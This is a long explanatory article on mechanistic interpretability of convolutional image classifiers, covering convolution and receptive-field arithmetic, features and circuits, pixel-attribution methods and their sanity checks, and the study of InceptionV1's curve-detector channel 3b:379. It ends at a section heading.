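# Mechanistic interpretability of convolutional image classifiers: from internal features and circuits to pixel-level explanations

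## How a convolutional classifier turns pixels into a class score

A convolutional neural network is a program for processing images whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. When used as a classifier, it takes the pixels of a photograph and returns one score for each class, such as "car" or "beagle". Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the correct class tends to get the highest score on a large set of labelled photographs. This doesn't require anyone to understand how the trained network computes its scores. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out, by working out what the network's internal parts respond to and how the weights combine those responses.

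Most of this research on image classifiers uses networks trained on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. Two designs are especially common. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the first as GoogLeNet, which interpretability researchers call InceptionV1. It has 22 layers with weights and about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to look at every one. The second is ResNet, a family of deeper networks introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015).

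### One convolution by hand

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, typically 224 by 224 each. One grid is enough to show the basic operation. Here is a small patch, dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, with a 3×3 filter beside it:

```
patch            filter
0 0 0 1 1        -1 0 1
0 0 0 1 1        -1 0 1
0 0 0 1 1        -1 0 1
0 0 0 1 1
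0 0 0 1 1
```

The network starts with the filter over the top left corner of the patch, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, and adds the nine products. Every pixel there is 0, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, the filter covers two dark columns and a bright one, and the sum is 3. The next step also gives 3. The rows below are identical, so the output is a 3×3 grid in which each row is 0, 3, 3. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) gives the general rule that a filter of width k fits into an input of width i at (i − k) + 1 places, which here is (5 − 3) + 1 = 3. Designers often add a border of zeros (padding) to keep the output from shrinking, or move the filter two pixels at a time (a stride of 2) to halve the output's width.

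After the sum, the layer adds a constant called the bias, which is zero in this example, and applies a nonlinearity. The usual one is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. It has no effect on the grid above. But if we mirror the patch, so that it is bright on the left and dark on the right, the sums become −3 −3 0, and ReLU turns them into 0 0 0, the same output the filter gives for a patch of uniform brightness. The filter therefore detects only edges that go from dark to bright, and detecting the opposite kind requires a second filter with the signs reversed.

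The filter applies the same nine weights at every position, so if the edge moves two pixels to the right, the response moves with it. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) calls this property translation equivariance. It makes the network much easier to interpret, because an explanation of one filter holds across the whole image, except at the borders.

### What one activation can depend on

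An activation is a single output number of a layer, and its receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect it. When a second 3×3 layer is stacked on the first, each of its activations depends on three neighbouring columns of the first layer's output. If the leftmost of these depends on pixel columns 1 to 3, the middle one depends on columns 2 to 4 and the rightmost on columns 3 to 5. Together they cover five columns, and the same goes for rows, so an activation in the second layer has a 5×5 receptive field.

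Three stacked 3×3 convolutional layers with stride 1 have a 7×7 receptive field. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built their VGG networks from stacks of 3×3 layers. With C input and output channels per layer, three 3×3 layers have 27C² weights, while a single 7×7 layer has 49C². The stack also applies ReLU three times instead of once.

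Strides make the receptive field grow much faster. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a formula in which each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it. InceptionV1 begins with a 7×7 filter at stride 2, so its first activations depend on a region 7 pixels wide. A 3×3 pooling step, also at stride 2, adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels, which makes 11. The next 3×3 convolution adds 2 × 4 = 8, which makes 19. For the last convolutional layer, Araujo and colleagues compute a width of 212 pixels in VGG-16 and 483 in ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 figure is more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image.

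Pixels in the receptive field don't all influence the output equally. In the two-layer stack, column 3 reaches the output by three routes, while columns 1 and 5 have one each. Counting rows as well, the centre pixel has nine routes and a corner pixel has one. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) proved that under simplifying assumptions about the weights, this influence approaches a bell curve whose width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. They also observed that the region of real influence expands during training. The receptive field limits where the cause of an activation can lie, but in the late layers of a deep network it excludes almost none of the image.

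### Channels, branches and shortcuts

A layer has many filters, and each produces its own grid of outputs. A filter together with its grid is called a channel. In this literature, "neuron" usually means a whole channel, and sometimes a channel at one position. The first layer of InceptionV1 has 64 channels on a 112×112 grid. A filter in the next layer applies a separate slice of weights to each incoming channel and adds the results, so a small grid of weights connects each channel to each channel in the next layer. In a 5×5 convolution, this grid has 25 weights, which determine the relative positions at which the earlier channel raises or lowers the later one.

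Pooling layers shrink the grid. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each window, so four neighbours with the values 0, 3, 1 and 0 become a single 3, and the position of that 3 within the window is lost. This makes the network less sensitive to small shifts of the object, but it also makes it harder to trace an activation back to exact pixels.

InceptionV1 gets its name from a module that runs several operations side by side. The first of these modules, 3a, takes in 192 channels and sends them down four branches:

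| Branch in module 3a | Channels out |
|---|---|
| 1×1 convolution | 64 |
| 1×1 convolution down to 96 channels, then 3×3 | 128 |
| 1×1 convolution down to 16 channels, then 5×5 | 32 |
| max pooling, then 1×1 convolution | 32 |

The module stacks the results into 256 channels. A 1×1 convolution mixes the channels at a single position. Here it mainly saves computation. A 5×5 convolution directly from 192 channels to 32 would need 153,600 weights, and reducing the input to 16 channels first lowers this to 15,872. This makes the network harder to analyse, because there is no longer a direct weight between one of the 192 channels and one of the 32. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the two sets of weights together to get one, which ignores the ReLU in between.

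ResNet adds a shortcut around each block of two or three layers. The layers compute a function F of the block's input x, and the block outputs ReLU(F(x) + x), with the addition done channel by channel. He and colleagues added the shortcuts because very deep networks trained badly without them. Their plain 34-layer network had a higher error on ImageNet than their plain 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%), but with shortcuts the 34-layer network had the lower error (25.0% against 27.9%). The shortcuts also matter for interpretation, because a channel's value after a given block combines what that block computed with what earlier blocks had already put there.

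### From channels to a class score

At the end of InceptionV1 the image has become 1,024 channels on a 7×7 grid. The network averages each channel over its 49 positions, which leaves 1,024 numbers. Each class has one weight per channel, and its score is the weighted sum:

score = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄F₁₀₂₄ (plus a bias)

where F is a channel's average and w the class's weight for it. ResNet ends the same way. A final function, softmax, turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total, so the probability of "car" can fall merely because the score for "truck" has risen. Analysts often work with the raw score for this reason.

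For example, if four channels have averages of 2, 1, 4 and 0, and their weights for "car" are 0.6, 0.5, 0 and 0.9, the score is 1.2 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 1.7. The last two channels contribute nothing, because the third is the most active but has a weight of 0, and the fourth has the largest weight but did not respond to this image.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* that this last step can apply the weights before adding up the positions, which splits the class score into one contribution per cell of the 7×7 grid. (They sum over positions where the network averages, which only rescales the weights.) The split is exact for grid cells but does not carry over to pixels, because each cell depends on a large part of the image through many layers of ReLU and pooling.

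### Activations, weights and attributions

The numbers above are of three kinds, which are easy to confuse. Activations, such as the averages 2, 1, 4 and 0, are the network's responses to this image. Weights are fixed once training ends and determine how the network processes any image. Attributions, here 1.2, 0.5, 0 and 0, measure how much each activation contributed to a chosen output for this image.

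An attribution depends on the weights, the activations and a choice of output. Choosing a different output changes the attribution even if the image and every activation stay the same. In one photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found the evidence for "dome" in the round upper part and the evidence for "palace" in the flat lower part. Luo and colleagues measure a pixel's influence by the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, and note that in most networks this derivative depends on the input as well as the weights. The dependence on the image is stronger in deeper layers, because a ReLU that outputs 0 passes on nothing from its inputs. Pixel heatmaps are attributions traced all the way back to the image.

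### Features, circuits and superposition

At each position, a layer has one number per channel. A *direction* is a weighted combination of those channels, such as 0.8 times one channel plus 0.6 times another. The simplest direction is a single channel.

A *feature* is a direction whose activation tracks some property of the image, such as a curve at a given orientation. It is harder to say what should count as a property. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, anything a person can understand, and anything a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They used the third, but admitted that it is slightly circular.

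A *circuit* is a subgraph of the network, consisting of a set of features and the weights that connect them. It may contain fewer than a dozen features in two neighbouring layers or span many layers.

A *polysemantic channel* responds to several unrelated things. The standard example, channel 55 of layer 4e in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. Such channels make weights hard to interpret, because a connection between two channels with five meanings each could stand for any of 25 relations.

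*Superposition* means that a layer stores more features than it has channels by giving them slightly overlapping directions. This works if the features seldom occur together, because they then seldom interfere. Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in very small artificial networks. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, one network fitted five features into two dimensions, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Superposition is a proposed explanation for the polysemantic channels that researchers observe. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes the two and says only that superposition may cause some of the polysemantic neurons found in practice.

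### Three claims to test

Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, set out a research programme for InceptionV1 in three claims, which they called speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

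"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" models its list of claims about neural networks on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong.

The first claim was already disputed when they made it. Other researchers had argued that such networks rely mainly on texture, and that neurons which seem to detect an object may instead detect something that often appears with it. For example, a fur detector and a dog detector will respond alike to most photographs. To tell which of the two a given channel is, researchers need images that the two would respond to differently.

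The second claim is the easiest to test, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights, and that prediction can be wrong. Even a correct prediction covers only a small part of the network, though. Olah and colleagues hoped that enough such results would together explain the whole model's behaviour, which would be a large further step.

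They described their evidence for the third claim as only anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture in AlexNet (an earlier ImageNet network), InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet. Those are low-level features, and similar-looking features in two networks do not prove that the networks compute them with similar weights. The other two claims could be true even if this one were false, but every new network would then need its own study from scratch.

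Suppose an analyst gives InceptionV1 a photograph of a street, and "car" gets the highest score. A heatmap for that score highlights the bottom edge of the car. The pixels there might have raised the score through a channel that detects wheels or through one that detects asphalt. If they acted through the asphalt channel, the network may misclassify a car parked on grass. To tell which, the analyst has to find out which pixels mattered, which features carried their effect to the score, and how the weights build those features.

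## Computing a pixel heatmap and checking what it can tell you

A pixel heatmap gives each pixel of an image a number for its contribution to one output of the network, usually the raw score of a class. These numbers are usually computed from the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel changes and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradient for all pixels in a single backward pass. In the formulas below, S is the class score and x is the image.

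### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

The simplest method multiplies each pixel by its gradient:

attribution of pixel i = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

In a linear model with S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient with respect to x₁ is w₁, and the product w₁x₁ is exactly what x₁ adds to the score. A ReLU network is also linear as long as no ReLU switches on or off, so without biases the products of gradient and input still add up to the score. Computing these products takes one backward pass and requires no settings.

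Gradient times input fails when the score saturates. For example, the output of the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients deals with this by choosing a baseline image x̄, usually a black one, and averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real image:

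attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × (average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the line)

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This equals f(2) − f(0) because the attributions always add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score, a property called completeness.

Each point sampled on the line requires one backward pass, and twenty or so points is a common choice. The baseline also affects the heatmap, because a pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline gets an attribution of exactly 0. With a black baseline, the pixels of a pure black tyre therefore get an attribution of 0, however much the network relies on them.

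### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. For each channel k, it averages the gradient of the score over all positions of the channel's grid Aᵏ, which gives a weight αₖ. The heatmap is then

ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

and the ReLU removes cells that count against the class. In InceptionV1 and ResNet, where the score is a weighted sum of channel averages, αₖ is just the class's weight for channel k divided by 49. Grad-CAM therefore reproduces the split of the score into grid cells that Zhou and colleagues described, without the negative cells. It also works for networks that end differently. It is cheap, differs clearly between classes, and avoids the speckle of raw gradient maps.

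The grid limits how much detail the method can show. For a 224-pixel image and a 7×7 final layer, each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide, so the method computes only 49 numbers for 50,176 pixels. Software then stretches the grid over the photograph by bilinear interpolation, as *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) describes, filling the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring cells. The result looks smooth but contains no more information than the 49 numbers. If the bottom of a tyre and the asphalt under it fall into the same cell, the method computes one number for both.

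Even 32 pixels overstates the precision, because a cell's receptive field extends far beyond its own block, and something outside the block can activate the cell.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards, but it passes down shares of the score where the other methods pass down gradients. The output starts with a relevance equal to the class score. Each neuron j then divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to its sum. If aᵢ is the activation of input i and wᵢⱼ the weight from i to j, the basic rule is

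Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 4 and two inputs with activations 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −2. The inputs contribute 6 and −2, which add up to 4, so they receive relevances of 6 and −2. Each neuron's shares always add up to its relevance, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixel relevances add up to the class score. This conservation property is exact only without biases, because a bias takes a share that never reaches a pixel. In the saturation example, the whole output of 1 comes from a bias, so the basic rule gives x no relevance. Gradient times input gives the same result, and the two methods are equivalent for ReLU networks without biases.

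The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions to the neuron above were 6 and −5.9, their shares would be 240 and −236. The variant LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this. LRP-γ multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ. With γ = 1, the shares in the first example change from 6 and −2 to 4.8 and −0.8.

LRP is attractive for circuit analysis mainly because its backward pass also computes a relevance for every intermediate channel on the way to the pixels. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) interprets these values as scores for how much each channel mattered to the prediction, and uses them as the basis for its method of conditional relevance.

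### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

The output of an edge detector, which uses no neural network, looks much like some heatmaps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether heatmaps change when the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, with random ones, block by block from the class scores down to the first layer, in 17 stages. At each stage they compared the new map with the original, using measures of visual similarity and rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They repeated this with small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

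The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, but the guided backpropagation maps did not. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, which gives crisp, attractive pictures. For one skeletal X-ray, the guided backpropagation maps from a trained network and a completely random one were almost indistinguishable.

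For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights. The outline of a bird stayed visible through several stages of randomisation because both methods multiply the gradient by the image, which leaves the bird's shape in the map even when the gradient is random.

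In a separate experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks on them until training accuracy exceeded 95%. Such a network has memorised the labels and does no better than chance on new images. On MNIST, its integrated gradients still showed the digit, and an analyst could easily have taken the heatmap for a sensible explanation.

Several replies followed. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had both helped to develop integrated gradients, answered an early version of the work in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They pointed out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and that with a black baseline all of these get an attribution of 0 in any network. Shared zeros inflate rank correlation, so two random positive vectors with zeros in the same half of their entries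 already correlate at more than 0.8. When they left out the black pixels and randomized the output layer, the correlation dropped to about 0.4, close to the 0.42 they got by multiplying the image by random numbers. With the signs kept, it dropped to 0. They added that none of this showed the method to be trustworthy. The results do give a practical reason to plot positive and negative attributions in different colours, since most of the dependence on the weights is in the sign.

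*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies the maps without changing the test. It compares the gradients for all classes, rather than using only one class as the usual methods do, and removes pixels that lose this comparison. With this change, gradient times input and LRP pass the test.

The choice of images may also have determined some of the results. Pictures in MNIST, and most in ImageNet, contain one centred object, and even a random network responds more strongly to the object than to the background. Correct maps for the trained and random networks could therefore look alike. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) introduced tasks in which the maps should differ. In one task, each image combined two small ImageNet pictures, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. After a ResNet-18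 was fine-tuned on these pairs to an accuracy of about 0.77, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, whereas for an untrained network they highlighted both pictures. Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on the weights, at least on tasks designed to reveal this.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, went further and argued that the test can reward noise and penalise accurate heatmaps. They proved that a map of pure noise gets close to the best possible score on the usual similarity measure, because one noise map doesn't resemble another. They also showed that a network can behave much the same after some of its weights are randomised. When they randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores before and after still correlated strongly, because the shortcut carried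 most of the signal around that layer. An accurate heatmap should hardly change in that case.

Binder and colleagues then ranked the methods by occlusion. On 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0), they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies, one by one, and measured how fast the prediction fell. LRP and guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which reverses the order from the randomisation test. Some of these researchers had helped to invent LRP, and they conceded that a partly blurred photograph is itself an unusual input, so occlusion is not a perfect criterion either. They advise using the randomisation test only to check whether a map reacts to the weights at all, and not to rank the methods that pass.

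Adebayo and colleagues offered their tests as checks to run before using a method, not as a judgment on existing methods.

### What a pixel's score implies about changing that pixel

Suppose a pixel has a high positive attribution. It is tempting to conclude that making the pixel brighter would raise the score, or at least that the network is sensitive to it. For integrated gradients, neither follows. Completeness fixes the total, and with a single input there is only one attribution for the total to go to:

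| Function | f(0) | f(2) | Integrated gradients at x = 2 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| x / 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this kind of example into a theorem. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, where linear means that if the model is a sum of functions of one input each, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. This includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. In the theorem, a user wants to distinguish two hypotheses about how the model behaves when one input varies within a small interval around its current value, such as "the score rises"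 and "the score falls".

The theorem assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the interval, as a black image does for any pixel that is not nearly black. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it, a condition that ReLU networks of reasonable size meet. Under these assumptions, no rule for interpreting the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off between false alarms and misses than random guessing. The proof changes the function between the interval and the baseline to give the attribution any desired value, while keeping the behaviour inside the interval the same.

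The theorem describes the worst case over all models in the class, and training might never produce such a model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten convolutional networks on each of three image datasets, MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), to average accuracies of 99%, 90% and 80%. For 20 test images and a sample of 10 pixels, they varied each pixel by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution predicted the direction or the size of the effect. Integrated gradients, SHAP and the plain gradient all performed close to random guessing, even though the theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is reliable for small enough changes.

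The experiments used single pixels in small networks, and one pixel out of hundreds seldom has much effect on its own. An analyst looking at the bottom edge of a car is concerned with a region, and although the theorem extends to groups of inputs, the experimental result may not. The practical lesson is narrower than the paper's title suggests. A complete attribution accounts for the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline, but someone who wants to know what a particular change would do should make the change and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that, assuming a limit on how steeply the model's output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether it responds to a 5% change in ten watermark pixels, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms.

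*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning that some nearly determine others. Its worked cases are decision trees and linear models, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are also strongly correlated.

### Do heatmaps help people predict a classifier?

A heatmap that is a poor guide to single pixels could still teach a person something about the network. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this on 1,150 people recruited online. Participants first saw images with the classifier's predictions. Most groups also saw heatmaps, one group saw none, and a control group saw maps of visually striking regions that were unrelated to the classifier. Participants then predicted the classifier's output on new images without any heatmap.

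There were three tasks. In the first, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second was a leaf classification problem that non-experts find hard. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. The score, called Utility, is the participants' accuracy relative to the group without heatmaps, so 1 means no benefit:

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet errors |
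|---|---|---|---|
| Control (unrelated to the classifier) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

People who had trained with Grad-CAM reached 84.1% in the last session of the husky and wolf task, compared with 62.9% for those without heatmaps. No method helped on the ImageNet errors, and Grad-CAM, the best method on the first task, scored lowest of all.

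The difference between the tasks makes sense, because even a coarse heatmap can show participants the rule by covering the snow and not the dog. In the ImageNet photographs, a heatmap may highlight the right object whether the prediction is correct or not. Colin and colleagues also found that none of the usual faithfulness measures predicted whether a method would be useful to people. Measures of how complex a map was, or how hard it was to tell what it indicated, were better predictors.

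### Where the methods stand in 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons still mostly use deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from highest to lowest attribution and records how fast the predicted probability falls, so a low area under the curve is good. Insertion restores the pixels in the same order to a blurred or blank image, so a high area is good. A random pixel order serves as the control.

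Two applied papers show how much the results of these tests depend on the images. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM did far better than random order on 200 test images, with a deletion area of 0.081 against 0.211 and an insertion area of 0.888 against 0.605. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a convolutional network for diagnosing plant diseases, Grad-CAM and a variant of it did worse than random on deletion, with 0.356 and 0.340 against 0.225, though the heatmaps still beat random on insertion. The paper attributes the deletion result to the leaf filling most of the frame, so removing one compact region leaves plenty of diseased texture elsewhere. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a bad deletion score can result from redundant evidence in the image as well as from a bad map.

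In recent comparisons, LRP with well-chosen rules scores higher than plain gradients. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a pointing-game score, which measures how often the strongest pixel falls on the object, of 0.556 for the gradient, 0.789 for SmoothGrad and 0.842 for LRP-γ. LRP-γ also beat the other two on pixel flipping, a test similar to deletion. The choice of rule makes a large difference. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) tested VGG-16 and VGG-19 on images reduced to their most relevant 25% of pixels. When LRP-ε selected the pixels, the networks classified about 2.5% of the images correctly, the worst result of any LRP variant compared. The paper's own new variant scored best, as is usual when a paper introduces a method.

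Good scores on natural photographs do not show whether a heatmap marks the evidence or only what stands out. *Feature salience* (2026) tested integrated gradients, two versions of LRP and other methods on images with and without watermarks and on images with altered lightness. It concludes that the maps depend more on how visually salient a feature is than on how useful it is for the task.

### Location without content

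Computing a heatmap can take just one backward pass, which runs in a fraction of a second, works on any image and needs no labelled concepts or prior guess about what the network has learned. Even an imperfect heatmap can reveal that a network relies on the wrong cue, as the husky experiment showed. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) makes this check systematic by comparing the maps of several models statistically. On a dataset of celebrity faces, both Grad-CAM and LRP separated a model that relied on hair from two others that relied more on the face. Because heatmaps are quick to compute and can find such cues, they are a reasonable way to decide which images and regions to examine more closely.

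A heatmap works best when the cue has its own location in the image, which was not the case in an example from Achtibat and colleagues. A network estimated the ages of three people, and the heatmap highlighted the eyes for all three. Further analysis suggested that the network had used large irides for a small child, visible eyebrows and the whites of the eyes for a young adult, and heavy wrinkles for a person over 60. Nobody could have identified these properties from the heatmaps, even though the heatmaps were correct.

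A heatmap also adds up the contributions of all channels at each pixel. Suppose the pixels at the bottom edge of the car in the street photograph raise the "car" score by 3 through a wheel channel and lower it by 2 through an asphalt channel. The heatmap shows 1, as it would if a single channel for dark horizontal lines had contributed 1 and no other channel had responded. An analyst has to look at the individual channels to tell these two networks apart.

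## Finding out what one channel responds to

An analyst who wants to know what a channel responds to can sort photographs by how strongly they activate it, optimise an artificial image to activate it as much as possible, or draw test images and see where the response stops. These methods have different weaknesses, so a careful study uses all of them.

The best-studied example is 3b:379, channel 379 in the second module of InceptionV1 (module 3b). OpenAI researchers spent months studying this channel and related channels, a family of ten in the same module. *Zoom In* argues that 3b:379 is a curve detector, meaning that it responds to curves of one orientation. The researchers chose curves because curves are only slightly more complex than edges, which nearly everyone agrees early layers detect, and because curves are easy to draw.

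### Real images from every activation level

The usual way to collect dataset examples is to run the network on a large set of photographs and keep the handful that activate the channel most. This is quick but leaves out almost everything the channel does. The OpenAI group therefore sampled image crops at every level of activation. They used the value before the ReLU, which also distinguishes a channel that nearly fired from one that was far below zero. For 3b:379, this value averages about −200 and is positive in only 11% of cases. Positive values become exponentially rarer as they get larger.

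| Value before ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | curves at the channel's preferred orientation |
| Weakly positive | imperfect curves, for example too flat or slightly rotated |
| Near zero | straight lines, images without arcs, some curves about 45° off |
| Strongly negative | curves more than 45° off |

The steady progression down the table is better evidence for a curve detector than the top row alone. A channel could respond most to curves but also weakly to something unrelated, and the images that activate it most would not show this.

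Photographs also contain misleading correlations. Many of the images that most strongly activate 3b:379 show clocks, which have round rims. A clock detector would produce much the same collection, so dataset examples can't show whether the channel responds to clocks or to their round rims.

Values near zero are also ambiguous because they can reflect either weak inputs or strong inputs that cancel. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) separately summed the positive and negative contributions to 3b:379 from the preceding layer. Both sums were close to zero for plain patches of colour. For other images both were large and nearly cancelled, for instance when a curve of the right orientation appeared in one place and an opposing curve in another. These images matter more for understanding the channel, because it would fire on them without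 its negative weights. Similarly, a banana detector may need negative weights to keep it from firing at a duck's bill. Hamblin and colleagues argue that the most strongly inhibiting images are a poor guide to these weights, since the ReLU turns every negative value into 0. They note as a limitation of their own method that superposition could produce large cancelling contributions even in an image unrelated to the channel's feature.

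### Counting firings or weighing them

One member of the OpenAI group checked the pattern more strictly by labelling over 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. He drew the same number of images from each activation range and sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images without a curve. The labels matched the activations well, and strong activations came almost entirely from curves.

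However, 3b:379 hardly looks like a curve detector when judged by counting images. Its strong activations are so rare that they are invisible on a plot of how often each value occurs. Most of its activations are weak, and the labeller did not see curves in many of the images that caused them. Most of the images he did label as curves also produced a weak response or none, because far more images fall at that end of the scale.

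The group therefore also weighted each firing by its size, which gives a group of images this share of the channel's average output:

share = (sum of activations in the group) / (sum of all activations)

Suppose that out of 1,000 crops, 890 give an activation of 0, 100 give 10 and 10 give 300. The 10 strongest crops are only 9% of those that activate the channel, but they contribute 75% of the total activation (3,000 of 4,000). For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together contribute 55% of the total activation.

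A good reason to prefer this share is that it fairly measures what the channel passes on. The next layer multiplies each activation by a weight, so an activation of 300 changes that layer's sum thirty times as much as an activation of 10. Max pooling favours strong activations even more.

It doesn't measure how reliably the channel detects curves, because a curve that the channel misses has an activation of 0 and drops out of the calculation. The group gave no figure for missed curves because labelling errors would dominate it. They also attributed the remaining 45%, a large share, to labelling errors and noise, and pictures of what had activated the channel did reveal faint curves that the labeller had overlooked. This explanation is plausible, but if every apparent counterexample may contain a curve too faint for people to see, it becomes hard to say what would count against the claim.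 Photographs alone can't resolve this, so the other methods use images made for the purpose.

### Optimising an image from noise

Feature visualisation starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase the channel's activation f(x):

x ← x + η × ∂f/∂x

Here η is a small step size. The gradient comes from the same backward pass that heatmaps use, and the weights stay fixed. The target f can be the channel's value at one position, its average over all positions, or the activation along any direction in the layer.

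Following the gradient without restrictions tends to produce patterns that activate the channel strongly but look like noise to people. Most of the work on feature visualisation has gone into regularisers, constraints that keep the image away from such patterns. One common approach is to shift, rotate or crop the image at random before each step, so that the optimisation no longer favours patterns that only work when every pixel is in exactly the right place. Another is to describe the image in a form other than pixels. Hamblin and colleagues, for example, use a method that treats the image as a sum of waves and optimises only their phases. They also apply random crops that keep 90% to 99% of the image, and add noise.

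A single run finds one image, and a channel may have several unrelated favourites. A diversity term deals with this by optimising several images together and penalising them for being alike:

maximise f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … − λ × (similarity between the images)

A large λ makes the images differ more but activate the channel less. For 3b:379, the OpenAI group got curves every time, even with a diversity term. If the channel had responded about equally to some other kind of image, the diversity term should have produced images of that kind too.

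The optimised images contain no clocks, because only the rim of a clock activates the channel. The main advantage of feature visualisation over photographs is that it leaves out details that don't affect the activation. The images also showed an unexpected weak preference for short lines at right angles to the curve. The group called this "combing" and considered several explanations, including wheel spokes and the marks on clock faces, without settling on one.

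The method has two limitations that better software won't remove. The regularisers partly determine what the image looks like, so some of its features may come from them rather than from the channel. The image also shows only what the channel responds to at the very top of its activation range.

### Drawn curves and tuning curves

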